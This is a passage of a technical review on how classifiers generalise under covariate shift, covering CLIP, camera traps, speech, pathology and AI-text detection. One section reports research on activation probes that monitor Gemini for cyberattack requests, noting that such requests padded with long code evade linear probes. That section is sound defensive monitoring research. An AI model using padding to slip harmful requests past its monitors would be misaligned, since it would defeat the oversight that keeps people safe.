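CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. During training, CLIP receives a large batch of images with their captions and learns to make each image more similar to its own caption than to the others. Let v be the embedding of an image, t that of its caption, and t₁, …, tₙ those of all the captions in the batch. The loss for the image is

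−log [exp(cos(v, t)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ)]

and a matching loss compares each caption with all the images. The constant τ is about 0.01 in a trained model, so small differences in similarity matter a lot.

CLIP can then classify images without further training by picking the class whose text is most similar to the image (Ding, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization*). If the similarity is 0.27 for "coyote" and 0.25 for "dog", and these are the only classes, the odds in favour of "coyote" are e² to 1, a probability of 88%.

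This zero-shot classification works well on images in unusual styles. Teterwak and colleagues measured its accuracy at 97.0% on PACS and 59.5% on DomainNet. Ordinary training in DomainBed scored 85.5% and 40.9%, even though it had labelled examples from the other styles in each dataset and CLIP had none. CLIP also used a newer type of network, however. On TerraIncognita, zero-shot CLIP scored only 33.2%, against about 47% for DomainBed's ordinary training.

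The successes may come from overlap between the training data and the benchmarks, since a collection of 400 million web images has something in common with almost any benchmark that researchers assembled from the web. Fang and colleagues reported in 2022 that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the distribution of its training images, and hardly at all from their number, the captions or the loss. The result doesn't show why that distribution helps. Varied photographs might teach a network features that also work on drawings, or the collection might contain a lot of drawings.

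### Photographs and drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations by controlling which images went into CLIP's training set. They began with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed near-identical copies, which left 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand. They classed an image as natural if it kept the fine texture of real objects, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and cartoons. Collages and other unclear cases went into a third class.

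They trained classifiers on these labels to sort the whole collection, and kept only the images that the classifiers could assign with about 98% precision. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, with the remaining 64% discarded. They also cleaned the test sets, which contained images from the wrong domain. For example, 111 of the 1,000 images they checked from DomainNet's photograph domain were renditions.

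They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The scores are averages over several cleaned ImageNet and DomainNet test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
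| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model in the second row can serve as an oracle for the one in the first, because it was trained on the same number of images but some of them came from the test domain. It scored 23 points higher on renditions, so more than half of its accuracy on renditions came from training on them. Its accuracy on natural images was less than a point lower than the first model's.

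Training on more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models trained only on natural images with models trained on random samples of the same size, from 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the natural-only models were about 0.4 times as accurate as the others on most rendition test sets. Their effective robustness on renditions was also much closer to that of networks trained on ImageNet, where renditions make up roughly 1% of the images.

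An earlier study by some of the same researchers seemed to show the opposite. They removed the images most similar to the test images from CLIP's training data, and the model still generalised well. But the pruned collection still contained at least 11 million renditions. A training sketch of a coyote can help a model classify a test sketch of a dog, even though the two images don't look much alike. Researchers call this domain contamination, to distinguish it from having the test images themselves in the training data.

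The models did generalise to some extent. The test sets have about 200 to 1,000 classes, so 17.8% is far above chance. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they learned from photographs was useful for renditions. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a far larger number of photographs.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not control which objects appear in each set. If web users often draw dragons and rarely photograph them, a model trained on photographs will do badly on drawings of dragons for reasons unrelated to style. This could explain some of the 23-point gap on ImageNet's classes, but it is unlikely to explain most of it because those classes are so ordinary.

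### Images that CLIP already knew

Teterwak and colleagues asked a similar question about fine-tuned models. They took a version of CLIP pretrained on LAION-400M, fine-tuned it on all but one domain of a benchmark, and tried to predict which images from the held-out domain it would classify correctly.

Visual similarity to the pretraining data predicted accuracy poorly. Each test image was compared with its closest match in LAION-400M, which was sometimes an exact duplicate. Average accuracy over five datasets was only about six points higher for images with a similarity above 0.86 than for the rest, and on VLCS it was lower for the more similar images.

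The alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between an image and the text for its correct class, measured before fine-tuning, was a better predictor of accuracy. Seeing similar images in pretraining may not be enough if CLIP did not learn the right name from their captions. Accuracy after fine-tuning was close to zero for images with very low scores and nearly perfect for those with high scores.

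They then used the score to split the five datasets. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and the few scoring above 0.4, because these often had the object's name written in them. They classed the remaining images as well aligned if they scored above 0.21 and as poorly aligned otherwise. They chose this threshold by looking at where accuracy began to rise. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets for zero-shot CLIP, a selection of the fine-tuning methods and the oracle.

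| Model | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 72.2% | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MPA | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MIRO with MPA | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Oracle | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

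Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining and fail to learn new features that generalise. CLIPood's accuracy drops from 84.7% on high-scoring images to 57.1% on low-scoring ones, partly because the low-scoring images are harder. Images tend to score low when the object fills little of the picture or the label is wrong. Among images scoring between 0.15 and 0.20, 11% in DomainNet and 23% in TerraIncognita had wrong labels. The oracle's accuracy also falls by 15 points between the two groups, so more than half of CLIPood's 28-point drop would have occurred even with training data from the test domain. However, the gap between CLIPood and the oracle grows from 6 points to 19, which does support their conclusion.

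Most of that gap comes from one dataset. The next table subtracts CLIPood's accuracy from the oracle's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| OfficeHome | −2.1 | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| VLCS | 4.5 | 1.3 | 11.7 |
| DomainNet | 6.8 | 2.7 | 14.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 33.9 | 29.9 | 63.3 |

TerraIncognita accounts for about 78% of the summed gap on the unsplit data. The average gap on the other four datasets is 2.4 points, and on their well-aligned images it is 0.4. Judging by these four, a pretrained classifier can mostly handle a new drawing style or a new photograph collection, although the average gap on their poorly aligned images is still 7.6 points.

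TerraIncognita does not fit the alignment explanation very well. Even on its well-aligned images, CLIPood is 30 points below the oracle. Teterwak and colleagues suggest this is because these images have a lower average alignment score than those in some other datasets, about 0.26 against 0.28, but DomainNet has a similar average and a gap of under three points. A more likely reason is that the score measures similarity only to the correct class. A grey night photograph of a coyote may have a similarity of 0.25 to "coyote" and 0.27 to "bobcat", so it would count as well aligned but be misclassified. Zero-shot CLIP classifies only 36.8% of the well-aligned TerraIncognita images correctly.

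### When fine-tuning makes CLIP worse

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's average accuracy from 71.5% to 65.5%. It helped on TerraIncognita, but on the other four datasets the average fell from about 81% to 72%. On those four, CLIP already worked in the new domain, and fitting it to the training domains made it worse there. This counts against the expectation that ordinary training will arrive at a robust rule by itself.

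The damage may be smaller with better settings. Teterwak and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for ordinary fine-tuning, but ran CLIPood with its developers' recommended settings. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a learning rate fifty times lower for CLIP. It also reports that a linear last layer on CLIP's frozen features averages 75.7% on the same five datasets, compared with 69.0% for zero-shot CLIP. That is only about three points below CLIPood. So the damage comes mostly from ordinary training changing features that were already good, which agrees with the frozen-feature results on the hospital slides.

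CLIPood avoids most but not all of the damage by staying close to the original model. On the well-aligned images of PACS, it corrected 70 of zero-shot CLIP's mistakes and introduced 179 new ones. On the poorly aligned images, it corrected 62 of the original 160 mistakes, leaving 98, and introduced 15 new ones.

Classifiers do very poorly on the same benchmarks without pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch using MPA, and it averaged 28.0%, compared with 73.6% when the same method started from CLIP. Each dataset has between about 10,000 and 590,000 images, evidently too few to learn visual features from scratch, let alone features that transfer to another style.

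### Is the TerraIncognita oracle too good?

Much of the remaining gap comes from TerraIncognita, so it matters whether its oracle is a fair reference. Camera traps take photographs in bursts. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which introduced the data, describes bursts of one to five frames taken about a second apart. Two frames from one burst often show the same animal in nearly the same position.

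Teterwak and colleagues held back a fifth of the images to test their oracle, and describe no step that keeps bursts together. If they split at random by image, a test frame from a burst of three had a 96% chance that at least one of its two neighbours was in the training set. The oracle could then classify the frame correctly by matching it to that neighbour. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) warns that this kind of split inflates accuracy, and assigns each burst entirely to training or to testing.

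The original experiments by Beery and colleagues give an idea of how large the inflation might be. They trained on photographs taken on even days at ten locations, and tested on photographs taken on odd days at those locations and on photographs from nine new locations, so no burst could be split between training and test.

| Input | Familiar locations | New locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
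| Whole photograph | 80.9% | 59.0% | 22 points |
| Animal only, cropped | 91.9% | 80.4% | 11 points |

If a fair oracle for whole photographs scored about 81% instead of 92.4%, CLIPood's gap on TerraIncognita would shrink from 34 points to about 22. This correction is rough, because Beery and colleagues used an older network, more locations and more classes, and a fair oracle built on CLIP would probably score above 81%. Near-duplicates could therefore explain up to about a third of the gap. TerraIncognita would still account for around 70% of the total.

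The table is also evidence about whether covariate shift causes the gap. Beery and colleagues found that the overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new locations, and concluded that differences in the mix probably did not cause the gap. But each camera has its own mix of species, which a classifier can learn by recognising the scenery. Cropping the images removes most of the scenery and halves the gap in percentage points, though the error rate still more than doubles at new locations.

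Other camera-trap studies have also found this problem. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites one whose best model correctly classified 95.6% of photographs from familiar locations but only 68.7% of those from new ones.

### Making CLIP forget

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, looked for harder tests that pretraining had not already covered. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, ranked by how unfamiliar each was relative to ImageNet. The more unfamiliar the dataset, the less fine-tuning helped. On the most unfamiliar datasets, every method that retrained the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP.

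However, their measure of unfamiliarity averages a score for the images with a score for the class names. The combined score had a correlation of −0.76 with performance after fine-tuning, compared with −0.61 for the class-name score alone and only −0.10 for the image score alone. These results are therefore better evidence of how classifiers handle new classes than of how they handle covariate shift.

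Their other experiment addresses the question more directly. Retraining CLIP without certain images is very expensive, so they tried to make an existing model forget DomainNet. They trained a small added classifier to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, and trained CLIP's image network to make that impossible. They also kept training CLIP on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to retain its general abilities. The table compares the result with a model that received only the captioned-image training.

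| Zero-shot accuracy on | Captioned images only | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| The 33 datasets | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the forgetful model on ImageNet. Several methods that protect pretrained features did well on ImageNet but badly on ImageNet-R's artistic renditions. MIRO, for example, scored 74.1% on ImageNet but 33.2% on ImageNet-R, down from 52.7% before fine-tuning. Staying close to a pretrained model apparently helps only if that model already performs well on the domain.

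The procedure is a crude substitute for a model that was never trained on such images. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, so some of the later failures may come from general damage to the network.

The paper's own method, CLIP-DCA, adds an extra output that learns to describe an image's style, and penalises any correlation between this output and the one that names the object. It does not try to remove style information from the network. The extra output learns about style from 4,096 generated images with captions, in 512 styles. After forgetting, CLIP-DCA averaged 52.1% on the 33 datasets, compared with 43.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, which rose to 49.0% when it was also given the generated images. The extra data therefore added 5.4 points and the method another 3.1. The image generator had itself been trained on a huge collection of pictures, so CLIP-DCA may have recovered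 some of the styles that CLIP had forgotten.

### Results from 2026

Lyou and colleagues report the highest scores among the 2026 results covered here, by a wide margin. Their method fixes one target for each class, the CLIP embedding of a text like "a photo of a coyote", and trains the image network to map every coyote image to that target, whatever the domain. The main loss term is the usual one for classification by similarity to these targets. A second term pulls the average embedding of each class towards its target. A third rewards the length of that average. Two embeddings of length 1 have an average of length 1 if they point the same way, but only 0.71 if they are at right angles. The third term therefore pulls the embeddings of each class together, which leaves little room for differences between domains.

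The table compares the method with zero-shot CLIP and CLIPood, as Lyou and colleagues report them, and with the oracle of Teterwak and colleagues.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIPood | Lyou and colleagues | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.1% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 97.2% |
| VLCS | 82.4% | 85.0% | 89.0% | 87.9% |
| OfficeHome | 82.3% | 87.0% | 93.2% | 86.2% |
| DomainNet | 49.7% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 70.4% |
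| TerraIncognita | 34.4% | 60.4% | 75.1% | 92.4% |
| Average | 69.0% | 78.6% | 86.3% | 86.8% |

The new method beats the oracle on four of the five datasets, but the oracle started from different CLIP weights and did not use this method. An oracle trained in the same way would probably score higher. On TerraIncognita, the new method still trails the oracle by about 17 points, half the gap for CLIPood.

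Other recent work has made much smaller gains. *SHED* (2026), which also starts from CLIP, reports 87.7% on OfficeHome, the same as the earlier method CLIPCEIL and more than five points below Lyou and colleagues' result. It improves on zero-shot CLIP by an average of 9.2 points, compared with 17.3 for Lyou and colleagues.

Pretraining on more images does not explain the success of Lyou and colleagues. They reached 96.9% on PACS starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, which contains few renditions. Replacing CLIP's text embeddings with random targets lowered accuracy only to 95.5%, so knowledge from CLIP's captions was not essential on PACS either. That knowledge mattered far more for DomainNet's 345 classes, where random targets cut accuracy from 58.3% to 36.4%. On TerraIncognita, DeiT, a network pretrained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, scored 71.5%, while DINOv2,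 pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, scored 63.6%.

Lyou and colleagues included DINOv2 partly because a network trained without labels is less likely to have already learned the answers to a benchmark. With DINOv2, their method still averaged 84.9% on four datasets, against 81.3% for the best alternative, but its lead on TerraIncognita was only 2 points, compared with about 12 when both methods started from CLIP.

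More relevant data also works for camera traps. Fergus fine-tuned DeepFaune, an open classifier trained on European wildlife by a French consortium of more than 50 partners, on 28 British classes. A separate detector first cropped the animals. On 1,850 images from contributors with no images in the training archive, the original and two fine-tuned versions all scored about 90% when judged on the same set of labels. Fine-tuning on only a tenth of the British training images gave similar accuracy. The animals and cameras differ from those of TerraIncognita, so the scores are not directly comparable, but 90% at new sites is far above the 30s and 40s that zero-shot CLIP and ordinary training score on TerraIncognita.

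A change of continent is much harder. *WildIng* reports that CLIP with a small trainable adapter reached 84.8% on the African photographs it was trained for and 16.2% on American ones. The species also differ between the two sets, so much of this drop is not covariate shift.

### Robust, or just more familiar?

These results could mean that broad pretraining makes classifiers robust by teaching them features that also work on kinds of image they have never seen. They could also mean that pretraining includes more kinds of image, so fewer are new to the classifiers, which remain about as fragile as before on those that are. Both readings are consistent with a high benchmark score, but they predict different results on a domain that is really missing from pretraining.

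If pretraining produces general robustness, removing all drawings from the training data should reduce accuracy on drawings only slightly as long as plenty of photographs remain, and the drop should shrink as the number of photographs grows. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a large drop that did not shrink over a fourteenfold increase in data. This is the best evidence available on changes of style, and it favours the view that pretrained models do well on drawings because they saw drawings in training. The study's largest training set was still much smaller than CLIP's, so the result could differ at greater scale, though the researchers see no sign that it would.

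The familiarity reading also predicts a larger gap to the oracle on images that the model learned poorly in pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues found this on four of the five datasets. This evidence is less direct because the alignment score depends on the correct label. Choosing images with low scores is therefore close to choosing images that CLIP already gets wrong, and methods designed to stay near CLIP will repeat its mistakes. The weak effect of visual similarity also rules out the simplest version of the familiarity reading, in which a model only needs to have seen an image that looks like each test image.

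The two readings also differ on fine-tuning. If only familiarity with a domain mattered, methods that start from the same network would do about equally well in a new domain. The results of Lyou and colleagues with a ResNet-50 suggest that a better method could still gain a lot, at least on PACS, where the training data always include two or three other styles. So the familiarity reading seems right about what web-scale pretraining contributes, but this does not mean that familiarity is the only way to do well in a new domain.

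TerraIncognita could provide a sharper test than drawings, because the rule for labelling clear photographs is the same at every camera. An experimenter would remove camera-trap photographs from the pretraining data, fine-tune a model on three locations, and compare its performance at the fourth with that of an oracle whose training and test sets share no bursts. If pretraining provides general robustness, the gap between the two should keep shrinking as the remaining pretraining data grow. If it provides familiarity with camera-trap photographs, the gap should stay roughly constant until the experimenter puts them back.

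## Does the difficulty appear outside image benchmarks?

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs and drawings, but WILDS, MMDG-Bench and more recent studies of speech, tissue slides, tables and text suggest that the difficulty also appears elsewhere. Classifiers lose almost no performance under some shifts and fail almost completely under others, sometimes within the same study.

### Speech in new acoustic conditions

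Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification*, built an unusually clean test of covariate shift. Their classifier decides whether a recording is in French, Spanish, German or Mandarin. The domains are clean speech, speech with people chattering in the background, speech in wind, and saturated speech, which has the distortion of an overloaded microphone. They made the last three by altering clean recordings on a computer, and tested every condition on the same list of utterances. The alteration cannot change which language someone is speaking, and the mix of languages is the same everywhere, so the label rule is about as fixed as it can be. (Real speakers also change their voices in noisy places, which this method leaves out.)

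They fine-tuned a pretrained speech network on 4,500 utterances, either all from one condition or split equally among three. A network trained on the test condition can therefore serve as the oracle. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test condition | Oracle | Ordinary training on the other three | MMD | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.3 | 93.7 | 95.1 | 94.8 |
| Chatter | 87.4 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
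| Wind | 81.2 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Saturation | 92.9 | 92.3 | 94.6 | 93.6 |
| Average | 89.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

Derrida and colleagues conclude that neither MMD nor DANN seems to outperform ordinary training, which is true on average. But MMD was clearly better than ordinary training on saturated speech and clearly worse in wind, and these differences cancel out in the average.

The average gap to the oracle is only about three points, but the gap can be much larger when a network is trained on a single condition. It also depends on the direction of the shift. A network trained on chatter scored 61.1% in wind, 20 points below the oracle, while one trained on wind scored 82.6% on chatter, 5 points below.

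The same paper then repeats the test on a much larger system that distinguishes 126 languages. The training conditions were clean speech, chatter and saturation. The new ones were wind, a different collection of background noise, and LPC10, a codec that compresses speech heavily. These are the results on read speech:

| New condition | Oracle | Ordinary training | MMD | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
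| Wind | 95.7 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Background noise | 89.4 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| LPC10 codec | 92.2 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 68.6 |

Ordinary training came within half a point of the oracle on two conditions but fell more than 23 points short on the third, compressed speech. The oracle scored 92.2% there, so compressed speech still contains enough information to identify the language, and compression does not change which language is spoken. The shortfall is therefore a large failure under almost pure covariate shift, and neither specialised method reduced it much. Results on YouTube recordings were similar.

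The two successes are less impressive than they look. Wind was an easy test for this system, since training on clean speech alone also gave 95.2%. The background noise was harder, and training on clean speech alone gave 82.5%, but training on chatter alone gave 88.2%. The chatter had in effect already exposed the network to similar noise. This fits the familiarity reading of large-scale pretraining.

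### Tissue slides from other hospitals

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue, which many hospitals now scan. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists differences between hospitals, including staining procedures, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols. None of these changes whether tissue is tumour or healthy, so the label rule for that distinction plausibly stays fixed. This is less certain for finer grades of cancer, on which pathologists disagree more often.

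Most recent classifiers for this task start from a pathology foundation model, a network pretrained on a huge number of unlabelled tissue images. This broad pretraining has not removed irrelevant differences between hospitals from the models' features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models and found that their features predicted which hospital a slide came from more accurately than the type of cancer. Mistakes about the cancer type tended to come from images of other cancers from the same hospital.

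The newer models have the same problem. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 of them on lymph-node slides. With these models, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier could tell tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99%, and could identify the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 100%.

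Encoding the hospital is not a failure in itself, because a classifier built on the features could ignore it. Grisi and colleagues therefore measured which signal dominates. For each small image, or tile, let a be the average distance to the nearest tiles of the same class from other hospitals, and b the average distance to the nearest tiles of the other class from the same hospital. Their margin is

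(b − a) / (b + a)

which is negative if the hospital matters more than the tissue. The median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models and negative for seven. For the model with the lowest median, Hibou-L, 99% of the tiles had a margin of zero or less, yet the same neighbour test still classified 97% of them correctly. That test had tiles from the same hospital to compare with, so its accuracy reveals nothing about how the model would do without them.

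The margin also predicted how much accuracy models lost when Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on data in which the hospital increasingly predicted the diagnosis, much as the background predicts the bird type in Waterbirds. Models with lower margins lost more accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 on test images from familiar hospitals and between 0.64 and 0.85 on images from new ones.

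How much accuracy a classifier loses depends heavily on the model. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, measured the loss for twelve foundation models and two older networks. They sorted the images of each class into five groups by appearance and held out one group at a time, instead of holding out a hospital. Their score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The larger recent models lost about 0.07 compared with an ordinary random split, and the older ones lost up to 0.36.

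The loss also varied by dataset, from an average of 0.02 to 0.23. Yajnik and colleagues attribute the highest figure partly to an ordinary split that puts tissue from the same patient in both training and test sets, which inflates the score before the shift. Bursts split between the two sets may have the same effect for camera traps. Yajnik and colleagues found little benefit from models with more than about 600 million parameters. Larger training sets may help more. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the robustness of 20 models and the size of their training sets, although none was fully robust.

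The most encouraging recent result comes from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which introduces SPECTRA. It uses a public dataset in which slices of the same tissue went through 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. SPECTRA fine-tunes a foundation model so that the features of a spot under one stain and scanner are closer to those of the same spot under another combination than to those of 899 other spots. The training data therefore show directly which differences do not matter. Domain generalisation benchmarks rarely include such matched images. In camera-trap data, for example, the same animal does not appear in exactly the same pose at two cameras.

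SPECTRA improved all seven models on the robustness index, a measure of whether features reflect tissue more than hospital. The index is the share of each tile's nearest neighbours that match it in class, counting only neighbours that match it in either class or hospital but not both. The models scored between 0.47 and 0.86 before fine-tuning and between 0.84 and 0.91 afterwards.

These gains probably overstate the improvement in diagnosis. The researchers used the index to decide when to stop training, and the accuracy of a neighbour-based classifier on the same benchmark changed by half a point at most. Grisi and colleagues also found that on the lymph-node slides, where SPECTRA's gains were largest, the index excluded more than half of the tiles for every model they tested. The models also improved on stains and scanners not used in SPECTRA's training, which is a better sign. They could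 find the same spot among 256 candidates from another scanner more than 99% of the time, up from 75–98%. For a new stain, the success rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The spots had appeared in training, so these results don't show whether the models improved on new tissue.

### Tables with a region missing

Natural splits of census data mostly involve concept shift, so the best tabular evidence on covariate shift comes from artificial splits, such as the missing regions used by Dimitriadis and colleagues. They measure performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average.

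On the 22 regression datasets in the comparison, LightGBM's R² fell by an average of 0.55 between an ordinary test set and the missing region, while that of the paper's own smooth-curve model fell by 0.30. The smooth-curve model's R² fell less on 18 of the 22 datasets. Without two of the datasets, the difference between the averages shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10.

The comparison leaves out the worst failures, which occurred on 13 of the original 40 datasets. On these, neither model had an R² above zero in the missing region, so neither had learned anything useful about it. Such failures may be rare in practice, because the regions were deliberately hard, but they show that the difficulty can arise without pixels or neural networks, since LightGBM uses neither.

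### Detecting machine-written text

Schools and publishers use classifiers to detect text written by language models. It is harder to tell here whether the label rule stays fixed, because the label records who wrote a text, and a person or a machine could write the same sentence. If a new language model writes more like people do, the best guess about who wrote some texts changes. If only the topic changes and the language models stay the same, the shift is closer to covariate shift.

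Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, tested this second case with texts from ten sources, such as Yelp reviews and news. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on nine of the sources and tested it on the tenth. AUROC averaged 0.934, compared with 0.982 without a shift. The drop was larger when the detector could flag only 1% of human texts. It caught 80% of machine-written texts without a shift, but 59% in a new source and only 27% among news texts.

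Even these figures are too optimistic, because they use a threshold chosen after seeing scores from the new source, and a school has to fix its threshold in advance. Without any adjustment, the detector gave 60% of the human-written texts from new sources a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written. The AUROC can still be high because it depends only on how the texts are ranked. If every human text scores 0.96 and every machine text 0.99, the AUROC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies every human text as machine-written. Something similar can happen in medicine. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites a study in which new scanners shifted the predicted probabilities for identical slides while the AUROC barely changed.

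A second experiment by Shen and colleagues tests new topics and new language models separately. The detector had to sort academic texts into human, machine and mixed. It was 93.7% accurate on familiar material and 92.7% accurate on texts from three unseen families of language model, but its accuracy fell to 72.7% on essays from an English test. Further fine-tuning on labelled essays raised this to 91.5%, which suggests that the essays were not inherently much harder. A detector designed for this benchmark scored 62.8% on the essays, so ordinary fine-tuning again did better than a specialised method.

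Detectors transfer very unevenly from one collection of text to another. One trained on a broad collection had an AUROC of 0.988 on HC3, an early set of ChatGPT answers, which is as good as on its own test set. Another, trained on peer reviews, scored only 0.533 on the broad collection, little better than guessing. *C-ReD* (2026) reports the same unevenness in Chinese, where training on questions and answers often transferred better than training on film reviews.

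Other studies disagree about how fragile ordinary detectors are. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that every family of detector lost between 5 and 30 points of AUROC when moved between two collections, but a fine-tuned RoBERTa still reached 0.966 in one direction. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports an average of about 0.42 on new topics for trained detectors, including RoBERTa, and 0.956 for its own method, which looks for rhythms in how predictable the words are. Shen and colleagues warn that several papers in this field compare a new detector with an old one without retraining the old one on the new data. This makes the new design look better than it is, as weak baselines once did in domain generalisation.

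### Classifiers that monitor language models

Companies that run language models also use classifiers to flag harmful requests. One kind that takes little compute is the activation probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmful prompts in training were short, while some test prompts were padded with computer code to nearly a million tokens (word fragments). A request for help with an attack is still a request for help with an attack when code surrounds it, so the rule for labelling prompts does not change.

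The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed, and the share of harmless long prompts that it flagged.

| Classifier | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
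| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, asked the same | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Compared with the fourth row, which can serve as the oracle, the linear probe fails about as badly as a classifier can, because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose the 100 tokens of an attack score +5 each and ordinary code tokens score −1. The attack alone averages +5, but inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is −0.999. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but this many code tokens can still outweigh the attack.

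The windowed probe takes the highest score of any ten consecutive tokens, and it nearly matched the oracle although its training data contained no long prompts. It assumes that one harmful passage makes the whole prompt harmful. Here, as in the theory, an assumption about the form of the rule made up for a lack of overlap between training and test data.

Using the highest score can also go wrong, because a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. If one window in a million looks harmful by accident, a prompt with 900,000 windows will trigger the probe about 59% of the time. Two other probes that use the highest score caught every attack in the long prompts but flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues also knew in advance that prompt length would change, and designed their probes for it. Training on long prompts would have been a more general solution, but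 it required 22 times the resources.

At least one shift in that study caused few false positives. The harmless traffic in training came from one Google product, while the short harmless test prompts included coding requests from another. The linear probe flagged about 1% of these prompts and the attention probe 0.3%.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested a wider range of sources, training probes for the intent behind a prompt on 28 datasets and testing them on a 29th, with each dataset held out in turn. The best design averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. The result depended much more on which dataset was held out than on the probe's design. The standard deviation of accuracy was at least 0.25 across held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 across random splits of the same data. Some of this may be concept shift, because different teams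 can draw the line between good and bad intent differently when they build their datasets, as may have happened with the labels in VLCS.

Probes for other properties have transferred better. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's code is correct. On new sets of programming problems, the probes stayed well above chance and occasionally scored higher than probes trained on the same kind of problem as the test set. They transferred better from hard problems to easy ones than from easy to hard. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) fitted a probe to activations for isolated words. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on other isolated words and 0.91 on words in natural text. The probe transferred this well only in an early layer. In later layers, where the activations also carry information about the surrounding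 text, it did much worse than a probe fitted to natural text.

### General models on easy questions

Today's strongest models are trained on so much data that it is hard to name a domain that is new to them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, instead tests whether such models are reliable on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

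The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

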